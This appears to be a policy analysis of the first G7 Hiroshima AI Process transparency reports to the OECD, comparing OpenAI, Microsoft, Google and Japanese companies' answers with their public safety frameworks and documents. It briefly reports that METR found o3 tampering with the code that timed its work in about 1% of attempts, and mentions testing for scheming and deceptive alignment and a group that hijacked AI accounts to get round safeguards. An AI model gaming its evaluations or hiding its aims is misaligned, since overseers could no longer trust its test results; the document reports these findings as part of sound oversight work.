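A maintained web page gives the current policy to an official choosing a supplier today, but an official who wants to know what Anthropic told the OECD in April 2025, perhaps to hold the company to it, needs a fixed text. Anthropic could have met both needs by giving a short answer with a link, as it did in 3a, or by linking to a dated copy. The OECD could also save every linked page on the day a company submits its report, without the Secretariat having to judge whether any of it was true.

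## OpenAI's 2025 report, checked against what was already public

OpenAI wrote out most of its answers to the OECD, whereas Anthropic had mostly given links. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is time-stamped 21:25 GMT on 15 April, the day of the first deadline. Bogen and colleagues count 30 pages in it and ten in Anthropic's. The report gives a fair outline of how the company handles risk, but many of its specific facts were already public, and its account of OpenAI's safety framework was partly out of date when the company submitted it.

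### What OpenAI wrote

None of the answers is just a link to another website, though 3c, on privacy policies, has only a couple of general sentences and eight links. Four answers only refer to other answers. One of these, 6c, is a poor fit because the OECD had asked about joint projects on AI safety and tools for evaluating risk, and OpenAI referred to its answer on watermarks and labels for AI-generated content.

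On risk categories (1a), OpenAI describes two systems. Under its Preparedness Framework, it rates models for a few dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. A company-wide process covers every kind of risk, including legal and reputational ones. Staff judge how likely each risk is and how much it could affect users, the public and OpenAI, then class it as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. This classification is the closest OpenAI comes to explaining "unreasonable risks", which the OECD had asked it to do. OpenAI mentions "defined risk thresholds" but does not give any.

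On testing (1c), OpenAI cites GPT-4o, a 2024 model that more than 100 outside red-teamers examined over several months. It also lists the US and British AI safety institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as outside testers of its models. It does not say what test result would stop a release. In 4a, it says that a group of senior leaders reviews safety tests before major launches and makes recommendations to management, while a committee of the company's board oversees risk decisions. A joint board with Microsoft also reviews launches "in certain circumstances", a phrase OpenAI does not define.

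The security answer (2g) covers all five parts of the question. OpenAI gives people access to unreleased model weights only if their role requires it, has a team that deals with insider threats, and undergoes an outside security audit at least once a year. It does not disclose how many people have access to the weights, what kind of attacker its defences should withstand, or who the auditor is. The answer is still fuller than the Anthropic pages used for the same question, which did not mention an insider-threat programme or how often security reviews take place.

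OpenAI is much vaguer about incidents (4d to 4f). It logs significant ones, investigates their causes and keeps the records for audits. It may inform business customers, researchers, regulators "where required", or the public if an incident has a broader impact. It doesn't name any government body it would notify of an AI incident, give a deadline or cite a past case. The closest it comes to describing cases is in 4g, where it links to its reports on influence operations and state-affiliated groups that misused its models. Its only firm statement about reporting to authorities is that it reports child sexual abuse material to bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

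In answer 3a, OpenAI states that it publishes system cards for "our frontier models and other significant launches", and it links to 12 of them at the end of the section. The scope of this commitment depends on which launches OpenAI considers significant. On 14 April, the day before it submitted the report, the company released GPT-4.1 without a system card, according to AllSides (2025), which summarises a story from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.1 outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming, but a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model". The release may therefore be consistent with answer 3a. But the G7 code calls for a transparency report on every significant new release, and OpenAI did not mention GPT-4.1 in its answers.

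### Where eleven of the statements came from

The table below checks 11 specific statements in the report against earlier documents to see how much was new. The main ones are OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that succeeded it, and *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), a blog post from 26 March. The trade publications SecurityWeek and eWeek also covered the company's security programmes. A statement marked "Not in the documents compared" may still have appeared earlier, for example in another blog post or on the website where OpenAI keeps its security paperwork.

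| Statement | Answer | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 outsiders, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, red-teamed GPT-4o | 1c | OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, August 2024 |
| METR tested the o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks, and Apollo tested it for scheming | 1c | The o1 system card |
| OpenAI entered into voluntary agreements with the US and British safety institutes | 1h | Public since August 2024 |
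| OpenAI rewards people who report security flaws through the platform Bugcrowd | 1e | Public since April 2023, according to eWeek |
| The security firm SpecterOps continuously simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems | 2a | OpenAI's blog post of March 2025; also in SecurityWeek |
| OpenAI proposes six measures for securing AI infrastructure | 2g | An earlier OpenAI blog post |
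| Models need adequate safeguards before release if they reach High, and before further development if they reach Critical | 1a | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, same day |
| OpenAI classes risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable | 1a | Not in the documents compared |
| OpenAI uses secure environments to test unreleased models, to work with sensitive data, and for red-teaming that might cause leaks | 2c | Not in the documents compared |
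| An outside auditor reviews OpenAI's security at least once a year | 2g | Not in the documents compared |
| OpenAI is reviewing ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, for future alignment | 4h | Not in the documents compared |

Six of the 11 statements were public before 15 April. For five of these, OpenAI gives a link in the same answer, so it wasn't presenting them as new. A seventh appeared elsewhere on 15 April, and the other four have no public match.

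The four unmatched statements are hard to check because an outsider cannot see which risks OpenAI classed as unacceptable or where it ran a test. OpenAI also does not say where one of the three classes ends and the next begins, which leaves them so general that almost any company could claim to use them. The conditions for secure testing are a little more definite, but OpenAI introduces them with "particularly when", so it may also use secure environments in other cases, or may not use them in all of these.

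The details about the yearly audit and the ISO standard are more useful. In the Preparedness Framework published that day, OpenAI promises only that auditors will check its security "regularly", so the OECD answer is more exact. The remark about the ISO standard shows that OpenAI was not yet claiming to follow it in April 2025. If the company later makes that claim, a procurement official can ask for evidence.

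The earlier sources are often more informative than the report. In 1e, OpenAI mentions its grants for cybersecurity research but gives no figures. In the March blog post, it wrote that it had funded 28 projects out of more than a thousand applications. eWeek reported that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions through the Bugcrowd programme, a number missing from the report.

Much of answer 2d, on data quality and bias, and part of 1b also come almost word for word from the GPT-4o system card. One of the few changes in 2d is to the examples of harmful material that OpenAI filters out of its training data. The system card lists child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but 2d leaves out the weapons information.

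OpenAI may have stopped filtering out this information, or someone may have just shortened the list, which was never meant to be complete. The difference matters because OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard against misuse of highly capable models. A government worried about biological weapons would want to know which explanation is right, but it would notice the change only by comparing the two texts line by line.

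### A safety framework that changed the same day

OpenAI published the new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the same date as its OECD report, and introduced the changes in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework now has "tracked" categories, for which OpenAI has set danger thresholds and tests every model the framework covers, and "research" categories, for which it is still developing tests. The OECD report uses terms from both the old and new versions of the framework.

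| Topic | Framework of December 2023 | Framework of April 2025 | OECD report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of test results | Scorecard | Capabilities Reports | Scorecard |
| Autonomy | One tracked category, "model autonomy" | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication in research | "Model autonomy" |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | No mention as a category |
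| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Absent from the list of capabilities tested |
| Condition for release | Risk rated "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for models at High | As in April 2025 |

The most serious mismatch is in how OpenAI judges its safeguards. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to test a model without safeguards, repeat the same tests with them, and record the second result in a scorecard as the "post-mitigation" risk. In the change log of the 2025 framework, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach" and replaces it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. Yet in answer 1a, it still tells the OECD that it records "post-mitigation risk in a scorecard", which a reader would take to be the current method.

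OpenAI probably drafted the answer some time before the deadline and updated only part of it, since the sentence on High and Critical models closely follows the new framework. The Secretariat would not have caught the error because it does not check substance.

The new framework is also clearer about who can stop a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can make it without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In the OECD report, OpenAI mentions the group's recommendations and the committee's oversight, but not that management can act without the group.

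The report also omits a clause that makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on its competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A government that relies on OpenAI's current safeguards would want to know that the company could relax them.

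The press covered the change to persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. In answer 1h, it describes some of these measures, including a ban on using ChatGPT for political campaigning. An electoral commission could learn the current rules from this answer, but not that OpenAI had just stopped setting a danger threshold for persuasion.

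The Decoder, a German AI news site, wrote that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, responded that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". In the OECD report (2a), OpenAI describes tests at five stages of a model's life, from before development to maintenance, but does not say how long any of them takes.

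### What a reader learned about o3

On 16 April, one day after the date on the report, OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers and can browse the web and run code. The system card for o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini, by OpenAI (2025), has the kind of detail that the OECD report lacks:

- On biology, OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that the model had not reached the High threshold, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and would probably cross the threshold soon.
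- On hacking, the security firm Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.
- On autonomy, METR spent 15 days testing early versions of the two models. It estimated that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. In about 1% of attempts, o3 tried to cheat, for example by tampering with the code that timed its work.
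- On accuracy, o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for o1, the earlier model.

OpenAI's report to the OECD contains none of these findings and does not mention o3, although it links to the system card of o3-mini, an older and smaller model. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for this, because the OECD did not ask for test results and the o3 results were still confidential on 15 April.

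However, the public could not read the report on that day either. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, dates the publication of the first reports to 22 April. By then, the o3 system card had been public for six days. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, the notice announcing the first 19 reports, nevertheless promised "unprecedented transparency" into how leading developers manage risk.

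OpenAI had already published the biology warning in the system card for deep research, an earlier product that writes long reports from web sources. The company's OECD report links to that card, but its own text only lists help with chemical and biological attacks as a type of risk that OpenAI tests for. An official would have had to open the right document out of 12 to learn that the risk was close.

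In the o3 system card, OpenAI calls for wider preparation for a world in which information is much less of a barrier to making biological weapons. It suggests better physical security for the materials. A government without a frontier developer could have acted on this warning, because health and customs authorities in any country could work on that without access to the model.

### The value of having it in one place

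The report still has some value because it gathers public facts in one place. Without it, an official would have had to collect them from system cards, blog posts, privacy pages and the Preparedness Framework. Those documents follow OpenAI's own priorities, while the report follows the OECD's questions, so the official can look up the same question in another company's report. On model security, for example, OpenAI reports a team for insider threats and a yearly audit. An official who found neither in another supplier's answer could ask that supplier why.

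The written answers also commit OpenAI to annual security audits, because the OECD would have grounds to remove the company from its list if the audits stopped. The commitment is still weak, because OpenAI did not name the auditor and someone would have to find out that the audits had stopped.

An official who read only the report would have misunderstood how OpenAI assesses its safeguards, and would have missed the rule about competitors and the warning about biological weapons. The report is more useful as a guide to the original documents.

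New laws have since led OpenAI to produce another document of this type. On 28 May 2026, the day the OECD launched Version 2.0 of its form, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers how its safety and security practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its models from cyberattacks. Officials in any country can read it, and OpenAI has a legal reason to keep it accurate. It overlaps with the parts of the OECD report that matter most to a government worried about severe risks, though the OECD also asks about subjects such as copyright, public education and the UN's development goals.

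## Microsoft's and Google's 2025 reports

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wrote out most of their answers to the OECD. Bogen and colleagues count 60 pages in Microsoft's report, the most of any in the first round, and 28 in Google's. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April, and Google's report of the same title came three days later.

Microsoft sells AI products, hosts models from other companies, including OpenAI, and trains its own smaller models, called Phi. Google trains the Gemini family of frontier models and runs them in its own services. The comparison below covers the questions on how each company classifies risks (1a), tests systems before release (1c), protects model weights (2g) and shares information about incidents (4f).

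### Classifying risks

In 1a, Microsoft defines three "tracked high-risk capabilities". The first is significantly helping someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the second is significantly helping someone carry out a highly destructive cyberattack, and the third is completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without supervision. Microsoft may release a low- or medium-risk model once it has appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and protection first. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can.

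The pledge to pause is unusually direct, but Microsoft does not say who would decide or what separates medium risk from high risk. The answer summarises Microsoft's February 2025 safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same name as OpenAI's 2026 document.

Microsoft also classifies the uses of AI. It limits "restricted" uses and advises customers against "unsupported" ones. Its Office of Responsible AI reviews "sensitive" uses, which could seriously affect someone's safety, rights or chances in life. Microsoft reports in 4b that employees submitted 396 cases in 2024, so the system was in use.

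Google writes that it has a taxonomy of risks, but names only broad headings such as safety, privacy and security. For severe risks it relies on its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. One set of levels covers misuse by people, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from those of its developers. Google does not describe any of the levels or say which kinds of misuse the first set covers. Its report never mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although the G7 code lists them among the risks to look for. Readers would have to consult the linked framework for these details.

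Both frameworks were in force, but their most important provisions apply only if a model becomes dangerous enough to reach a threshold. Google, for example, writes that it "may" use automated monitoring on models that could deceive their developers. Neither company discloses whether any of its models had reached a threshold.

### Testing before release

Microsoft and Google both describe their tests in some detail, but neither names a result that would hold a model back.

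Microsoft's product teams usually test their own systems, and the company reviews the results before launch. Systems designated as high-risk go to the AI Red Team, a group founded in 2018 that works independently of the product teams. Microsoft does not explain who makes the designation. It describes PyRIT, an automated red-teaming tool that it released in February 2024 and that anyone can use. A government with a few software engineers could run it on a system it was considering buying.

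In 1b, Microsoft explains its automated tests step by step but gives no results. One AI model simulates a hostile user in conversations with the system under test. Another model evaluates the conversations, following instructions from human experts. Staff compare its evaluations with human ones and adjust the instructions. In 2024, Microsoft extended these tests to election information and to protected material such as song lyrics.

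Google tests its models for risks such as self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of themselves), offensive cyber capabilities, harm to children and persuasion, and then tests each application separately. It still tested for persuasion in the same week that OpenAI removed that risk from its safety framework. Google names two internal red teams, one for security and one for harmful content, and says that test results help "inform launch decisions".

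In 4a, Google says that Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews test data and that its decisions "inform releases". It is unclear from this wording whether the council can stop a release or only advise against it.

OpenAI had named its outside testers, but Microsoft and Google do not name any organisation that tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft refers to "qualified and expert external actors". Google says that outside groups, including "a government body", tested Gemini 1.5, some full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google does not say which government was involved, though other governments might want to ask that government about its findings.

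Microsoft is more open than Google about the limits of testing. In question 1e, the OECD asks companies what caveats apply to their risk metrics. Microsoft answers that many widely used benchmarks do not translate well to real-world settings and cover fewer languages than the models can handle. The language gap should interest governments whose languages are missing from the benchmarks. Google lists metrics and a reward scheme for people who find flaws, but gives no caveats.

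### Protecting model weights

Microsoft answers the five parts of 2g one by one and presents all the measures it lists as current practice. It encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, keeps development and production systems apart, and gives employees access only when they need it. It applies stricter controls to highly capable models but does not describe those controls. It reviews its security standards and individual systems at least once a year, and also reviews systems at the design stage and before major updates. A named team looks for insider threats.

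Microsoft's report also includes less useful figures. Microsoft writes that it employs more than 10,000 security researchers, analysts and threat hunters, and that it tracked over 300 threat actors in 2023, including 160 nation-state actors. These numbers show the size of the company's security operation, but not how many employees can access the weights of a given model or whether an outside firm has tried to steal them. Microsoft also doesn't make clear whether the same controls protect the models it hosts for other companies.

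Google's answer is more general. The company stores its models on its own infrastructure, follows its Secure AI Framework, monitors its systems around the clock and has a team for insider threats. It describes its security reviews as "routine" and "regular" but gives no interval. An official who had read Microsoft's or OpenAI's answer could ask Google for one. Google also claims "the strongest security and privacy guarantees", which nobody could test.

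The statement about monitoring repeats, in almost the same words, a sentence on a Google DeepMind policy page for an AI summit. The PDF copy of Google's report on the OECD's transparency site (Google, 2025) shows that the link beside the statement leads to that page and highlights the sentence. The linked section has the same heading as Anthropic's 2023 reply to the British government on model weights, so Google probably reused its own reply to that enquiry.

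### Sharing information about incidents

In 4f, Microsoft describes how an international group collected customer passwords and other credentials exposed on public websites and used them to break into accounts with AI services. The group altered what the services could do and sold access to others, with instructions for producing harmful content. Microsoft sued the group in the Eastern District of Virginia, where a judge unsealed the complaint in January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four of the main developers. It also revoked the group's access and seized a website under a court order.

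Anyone can check this account against the court's records. The case was already public, so the answer did not serve as a warning, but a national cybersecurity agency could still learn from it how such an attack works.

In 4d, Microsoft states that all of its AI incidents in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get around its security, and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. It does not say how many incidents there were or how it defines an incident. It says it discloses incidents to government agencies "when required", but does not name the agencies.

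Microsoft also describes a programme through which it gives security software makers details of flaws before releasing its monthly update. An official could ask whether the firms that protect the government's computers belong to this programme.

Google answers 4f in three sentences and gives two examples through links. One link goes to a May 2024 blog post about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search engine, and the other goes to a status page for its cloud services. Google does not say in the report what went wrong in either case. Under 4e, it cites the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which does not include governments. Google mentions this agreement in four places in the report.

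### How each company's business shapes its report

Microsoft sells to organisations, so its report is mostly about products and customers. The company has published 40 "Transparency Notes" since 2019, which explain what its platform services can do and how customers should use them. It also offers to defend paying customers against copyright claims over AI output.

Microsoft reveals much less about the most capable models it sells. The model documentation it cites concerns Phi, while many of its products run on models from OpenAI. It calls DALL·E, which OpenAI developed, "our flagship generative AI image generator". It describes how testers probed OpenAI's GPT-4o before the launch of Copilot Voice, a spoken assistant, but doesn't say whether it does the same for every OpenAI model. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published a little later, is clearer. It states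 that the company's reviews and red-teaming in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service.

Microsoft's report to the OECD also does not mention the joint board that OpenAI says reviews some launches, so a reader cannot tell whether Microsoft could delay an OpenAI model.

Google controls the whole process from training to the finished service, so it can describe more of that process. In 2a, it says it releases products in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers and then to a small share of users. It also introduces them country by country and language by language. A government could ask when a product reached its country and whether anyone had tested it in the local language. For test results and training data, Google refers readers to its model cards and technical reports.

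### What a long answer contains

Microsoft's answer to question 4b, on whether relevant staff receive training, is more than 2,000 words long, while Google's is two sentences. Comparing them is a fair way to test whether officials learn more from a longer report.

The part about training contains many figures. By January 2025, 99% of employees had completed a course on business conduct that includes responsible AI. Seven optional sessions had 6,798 attendees in total. These figures are of little use to an official because high attendance does not show that staff follow the rules.

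The rest of the answer is more useful, although it has little to do with training. Microsoft says it sends a system to its sensitive-uses team if the system could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A procurement office could adopt the same criteria for its own purchases and ask Microsoft whether a product has gone through the review. Microsoft does not disclose how many of the 396 cases led it to change or drop a product.

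It then describes one case in detail, Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main danger is that a draft contains findings the radiologist did not make, or leaves out real ones. Microsoft designed the tool to run only when the radiologist asks for it, and no draft can enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. More than 100 American radiologists tried it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits.

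About a quarter of the drafts needed larger changes or were rejected. Microsoft doesn't report how many contained dangerous errors, so a health ministry could ask for that figure. It could also request the tool's Transparency Note, which Microsoft offers to prospective customers. At the time, Microsoft described the tool as available to radiologists across the United States, so a ministry in another country would also need to ask about tests in its own hospitals and language.

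These 2,000 words are therefore informative, but mainly for buyers. A ministry worried about biological weapons would learn nothing relevant from them. Elsewhere, some of the length is repetition. Microsoft pasted one introductory paragraph into 1a twice, copied much of 2b from 1b, and repeated several paragraphs of 6a in 6c.

Part of the text seems to come from a draft of Microsoft's annual report. In 1b, the company refers readers to "Section 5D", which does not exist on the OECD's form, and long passages of 4a and 4b reappear almost word for word in the annual report. MSPowerUser's *Microsoft's 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach* dates that report to 20 June 2025. Some details, including the training figures, were therefore on the OECD's website about two months before Microsoft published them in its own report.

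### Six statements against the four tests

| Statement | Specific | New in April 2025 | Checkable | Timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tracks three dangerous capabilities | Yes | No, public since February | Yes, in its framework | Until the framework changed in 2026 |
| Microsoft reviews security standards at least once a year | Yes | Unclear | Hardly | Yes |
| 99% of Microsoft's employees completed a course that covers responsible AI | Yes | Apparently | No | Yes |
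| Microsoft sued a group that sold access to hijacked AI accounts | Yes | No, public since January | Yes, in court records | Too late as a warning |
| Google monitors its systems around the clock | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Yes | No, Google links to an earlier announcement | Yes, in a register of certificates | Yes, while the certificates are valid |

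The only apparently new statement, on staff training, is probably the least useful to a foreign government. The certificates are more useful because an independent body has examined how Google manages AI in these products. Microsoft reports the same certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, while OpenAI was still reviewing the standard. A procurement official could make certification a condition of a contract, although it does not show what a model can do.

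Both reports are more useful than a set of links because they leave a fixed text that readers can compare with what happened later. In 3a, for example, Microsoft wrote in April that its annual report would appear "next month", and it came out in late June. That delay is trivial, but readers can make the same comparison on serious matters. In February 2026, Microsoft added thresholds for two more dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation, to its safety framework. Both were missing from the 2025 answer, which remained Microsoft's latest statement to the OECD until its next report, dated 2 October 2026 in the OECD's list.

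## The Japanese companies' reports and Japan's aims

Nine of the first 24 reports came from Japan, two more than from the United States. According to the OECD's list, seven Japanese companies reported in April 2025. They were the telecommunications operators NTT, KDDI and SoftBank, the technology companies NEC and Fujitsu, the internet company Rakuten, and Preferred Networks, which trains language models and designs chips. The industrial group Hitachi and ABEJA, a smaller AI company, reported in November.

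The Japanese reports are fairly short. Bogen and colleagues count 10 to 18 pages in each, with an average of about 15, compared with an average of 28 for the seven American reports. Several of the Japanese companies admit that they do not do certain things, an admission the American developers rarely made.

### Preferred Networks, a model developer

Preferred Networks trains PLaMo, a family of language models for Japanese language and culture. The company's answers on testing are hard to reconcile. In 1c, on testing before systems leave development, it says only that it is considering red-teaming for its language-model products. In 1f, it says that an outside organisation will do the red-teaming. But in 2e, which is about intellectual property, it says that it conducts red-teaming "as necessary", and in 2h it says the same about its products. It may have red-teamed other products but not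 yet its language models, though it doesn't explain this.

The company also names AnswerCarefully and BBQ, two public datasets for checking a model's answers. BBQ is a hand-built set of questions for detecting bias. In 2b, the company calls using the datasets "our plan", but in 2d it says this is still under consideration. The report does not describe any completed safety test of a PLaMo model.

Preferred Networks is more open about training data (3d). It links to a blog post, a research paper and a download site for PLaMo 100B, one of its larger models. This information was already public, but anyone can check it. But the company does not disclose test results "unless required by contract".

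Preferred Networks' statement that it was still considering red-teaming is probably the most useful one in its report. An outsider could not easily confirm it, but a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own testing. Officials could also follow it up a year later, though not through the OECD, because the company had no second report on the list by the end of November 2026.

### NTT and KDDI, two telecommunications operators

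NTT sorts AI projects into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high and limited. It seeks third-party red-teaming for language models that the general public uses. For systems that serve a single organisation, its own staff check that everything works. Most of these are retrieval-augmented systems, in which a model looks up an organisation's documents before it answers.

NTT has its own language model, tsuzumi, but never names it in the report. In 2g, it says its systems use existing foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) and that it does not currently train them further. Yet in 2d it describes how it screens data for "the LLMs we provide", and in 3d it says it keeps its training data in good order but does not disclose it. A reader could easily conclude from 2g that NTT only uses other companies' models.

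NTT had been much clearer four months earlier in *Advancing AI With Trust and Integrity* (2024), which described tsuzumi by name and explained that it could read charts and handwritten forms. NTT also argued there that a small model trained on carefully selected material is easier to secure and control.

Different departments may have written different answers. A stray Japanese word meaning "addendum" was left at the top of 2g, which suggests someone assembled the text in a hurry. In 3e, NTT tells the OECD that it has not yet produced a transparency report but plans to, although this submission is itself called a transparency report.

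KDDI answers the question on testing (1c) by describing a risk review, but it doesn't describe a test of any model. Project teams fill in a risk checklist while planning a system, and internal auditors interview them about their answers. When needed, KDDI also consults an advisory board with outside experts. In 2b, it says the checklist gives examples of suitable tests for each risk but does not report which tests it has run.

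KDDI develops its models through a subsidiary, ELYZA, and describes ELYZA's practices only in its answers on data quality and copyright. ELYZA automatically removes offensive, discriminatory and sexual material from its data, and staff remove other harmful content by hand. It does not collect data from websites whose owners disallow automated access. These practices are specific, and a website owner could check the last one against server records. KDDI writes nothing about the capabilities of ELYZA's models.

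KDDI's answer to 3a may matter more to a procurement office. The company gives the terms of use for its advanced AI systems to actual users but does not publish them, so a public body would have to ask for them before signing a contract.

### Testing and committees at the other companies

| Company | Testing | Committee | What it withholds or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Hostile questions in fixed risk categories, with the results used in further training | AI Ethics Committee with outside experts, since April 2024 | The standards that a service must meet before release |
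| NEC | Red-teaming and attempts to break into systems, depending on the security level | Digital Trust Advisory Council | Its rules for governing AI, and any incidents |
| Rakuten | Security and safety tests, then checks by the quality control department | AI & Data Committee | Six answers are just "N/A" |
| Fujitsu | An automated scanner that covers more than 7,700 known weaknesses | External advisory committee on AI ethics | Test results, which it discusses with customers during contract talks |

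SoftBank says in 1c that it does not release a commercial service that fails its quality standards. That is a firmer rule than Microsoft or Google gave, but an outsider cannot tell how strict it is without knowing the standards. SoftBank also reports having had no AI incidents. It describes its AI Ethics Committee in almost the same words in five answers, including one on the UN's development goals. SoftBank Group also describes the committee on its website, so its existence is easy to confirm.

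SoftBank, KDDI and NEC do not say whether their outside experts can stop a release. KDDI's board offers "insights", and SoftBank's committee is meant to bring in different views. A ministry can learn from the reports that these bodies exist, but not whether any of them has ever changed a decision.

NEC unusually counts testing as independent and external even when the testers are an in-house team or specialists from another NEC group company, as long as they do not belong to the project. It does send generative AI to outsiders for security checks. NEC is also more exact than most about timing. It scans internet-facing servers four times a year and reviews its security measures twice a year.

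Rakuten provides one of the few figures. It assessed 48 uses of AI for risk between January and March 2025, but does not say how many it changed or rejected. Fujitsu had announced its scanner, developed with Ben-Gurion University, in a press release in December 2024. The company also reviews every AI business deal for ethical risks. Hitachi starts from ethical principles that cover planning, use and maintenance.

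Officials can compare the companies on at least one point, whether they reward people who report weaknesses (1e). NTT, NEC, KDDI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks all report having no such programme, while OpenAI and Google have one. A ministry that wanted more outsiders to test Japanese AI systems could start with these five companies.

### Frontier capabilities and foreign models

NTT, NEC, KDDI, SoftBank, Rakuten and Preferred Networks write about biased answers, leaks of personal data, copyright and false statements by chatbots. They do not mention tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or self-replication. The OECD's form did not list these risks, and the companies' customers are less likely to encounter them.

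The more extreme dangers are also less pressing for the companies' models. Before March 2026, Rakuten had developed models with about 7 billion and 47 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training (Rakuten, 2026). In slides for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, NTT (2026) describes tsuzumi 2, a 30-billion-parameter model from October 2025, and claims it is better at Japanese than GPT-4o, an American model from 2024. A model can be excellent at Japanese and cheap to run without being near the frontier. NTT promotes tsuzumi 2 mainly for handling confidential information.

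Japan is therefore in much the same position as other countries without a frontier developer, though it has a larger AI industry than most. Domestic companies' use of foreign models matters a great deal to the governments of these countries. If an American developer withdrew a model or found a serious flaw in it, officials would want to know which telephone networks and local governments relied on it.

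The reports do not contain this information. Rakuten says that it adopts outside generative models only if they meet its security requirements, but it does not list the requirements or the models. NTT does not name the foundation models under its systems. KDDI names Amazon Web Services Japan as a partner in bringing generative AI to businesses and local governments. It also mentions models from start-ups and open-source projects but does not name them. The OECD did not ask for suppliers' names, so the companies did not skip a question by leaving them out.

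### What Japan wanted from the scheme

Of Japan's aims, international standing has the clearest evidence. On its page *Reporting Framework*, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls the framework a "direct outcome" of the process that began under Japan's G7 presidency. In July 2025, Iida Yoichi of the ministry joined a panel on the framework at an event that presented it as global AI governance from Japan. A Cabinet Office official closed the event, according to the programme in Ema's (2025) slides, *HAIP報告枠組みの全体概要と参加企業へのインタビュー結果報告*.

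That November, the University of Tokyo and the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, organised an event to teach companies how to prepare a report. The Cabinet Office, the communications ministry and Japan's AI Safety Institute also supported it. In *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), Tokyo College, part of the university, wrote that it was no exaggeration to say Japan was leading international disclosure on AI governance, based on the number of Japanese participants.

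The organisers, not the government, made that claim. It is also rather generous, because the number of reports is a poor measure of how much they disclose. Japan had also lost its lead in numbers by the end of November 2026, when the OECD listed ten reports from France for that year and eight from Japan.

A common format was another attraction. Ema highlights in the slides that readers can compare all the reports on one website. The G7, including Japan, had also wanted to spare companies from writing the same thing for several schemes. Japanese companies have good reason to want this too. NTT draws its definitions of risk from both the EU's AI Act and Japanese guidelines, and KDDI also uses a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

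It is less certain how much work the scheme saves the companies. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework. A company could reuse text from its report elsewhere, but it would still have to meet each country's legal requirements separately.

The communications ministry particularly emphasizes what companies gain internally, describing the scheme as a way to build their skills and coordination as well as a tool for transparency. NTT had similar reasons for supporting it. In a case study for a handbook by Tokyo College (2026), Muneki Nemoto of NTT says the company treats AI risk management as an area for cooperation, not competition. He also says NTT joined the OECD's task force and has since discussed the Hiroshima process with officials and parliaments in Japan and abroad.

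If this was the main purpose, a report could be a success for the Japanese government even when it contained little detail, because writing it might have forced a company's legal department and research laboratory to agree on who tests a model. Readers outside the company would see little of that benefit.

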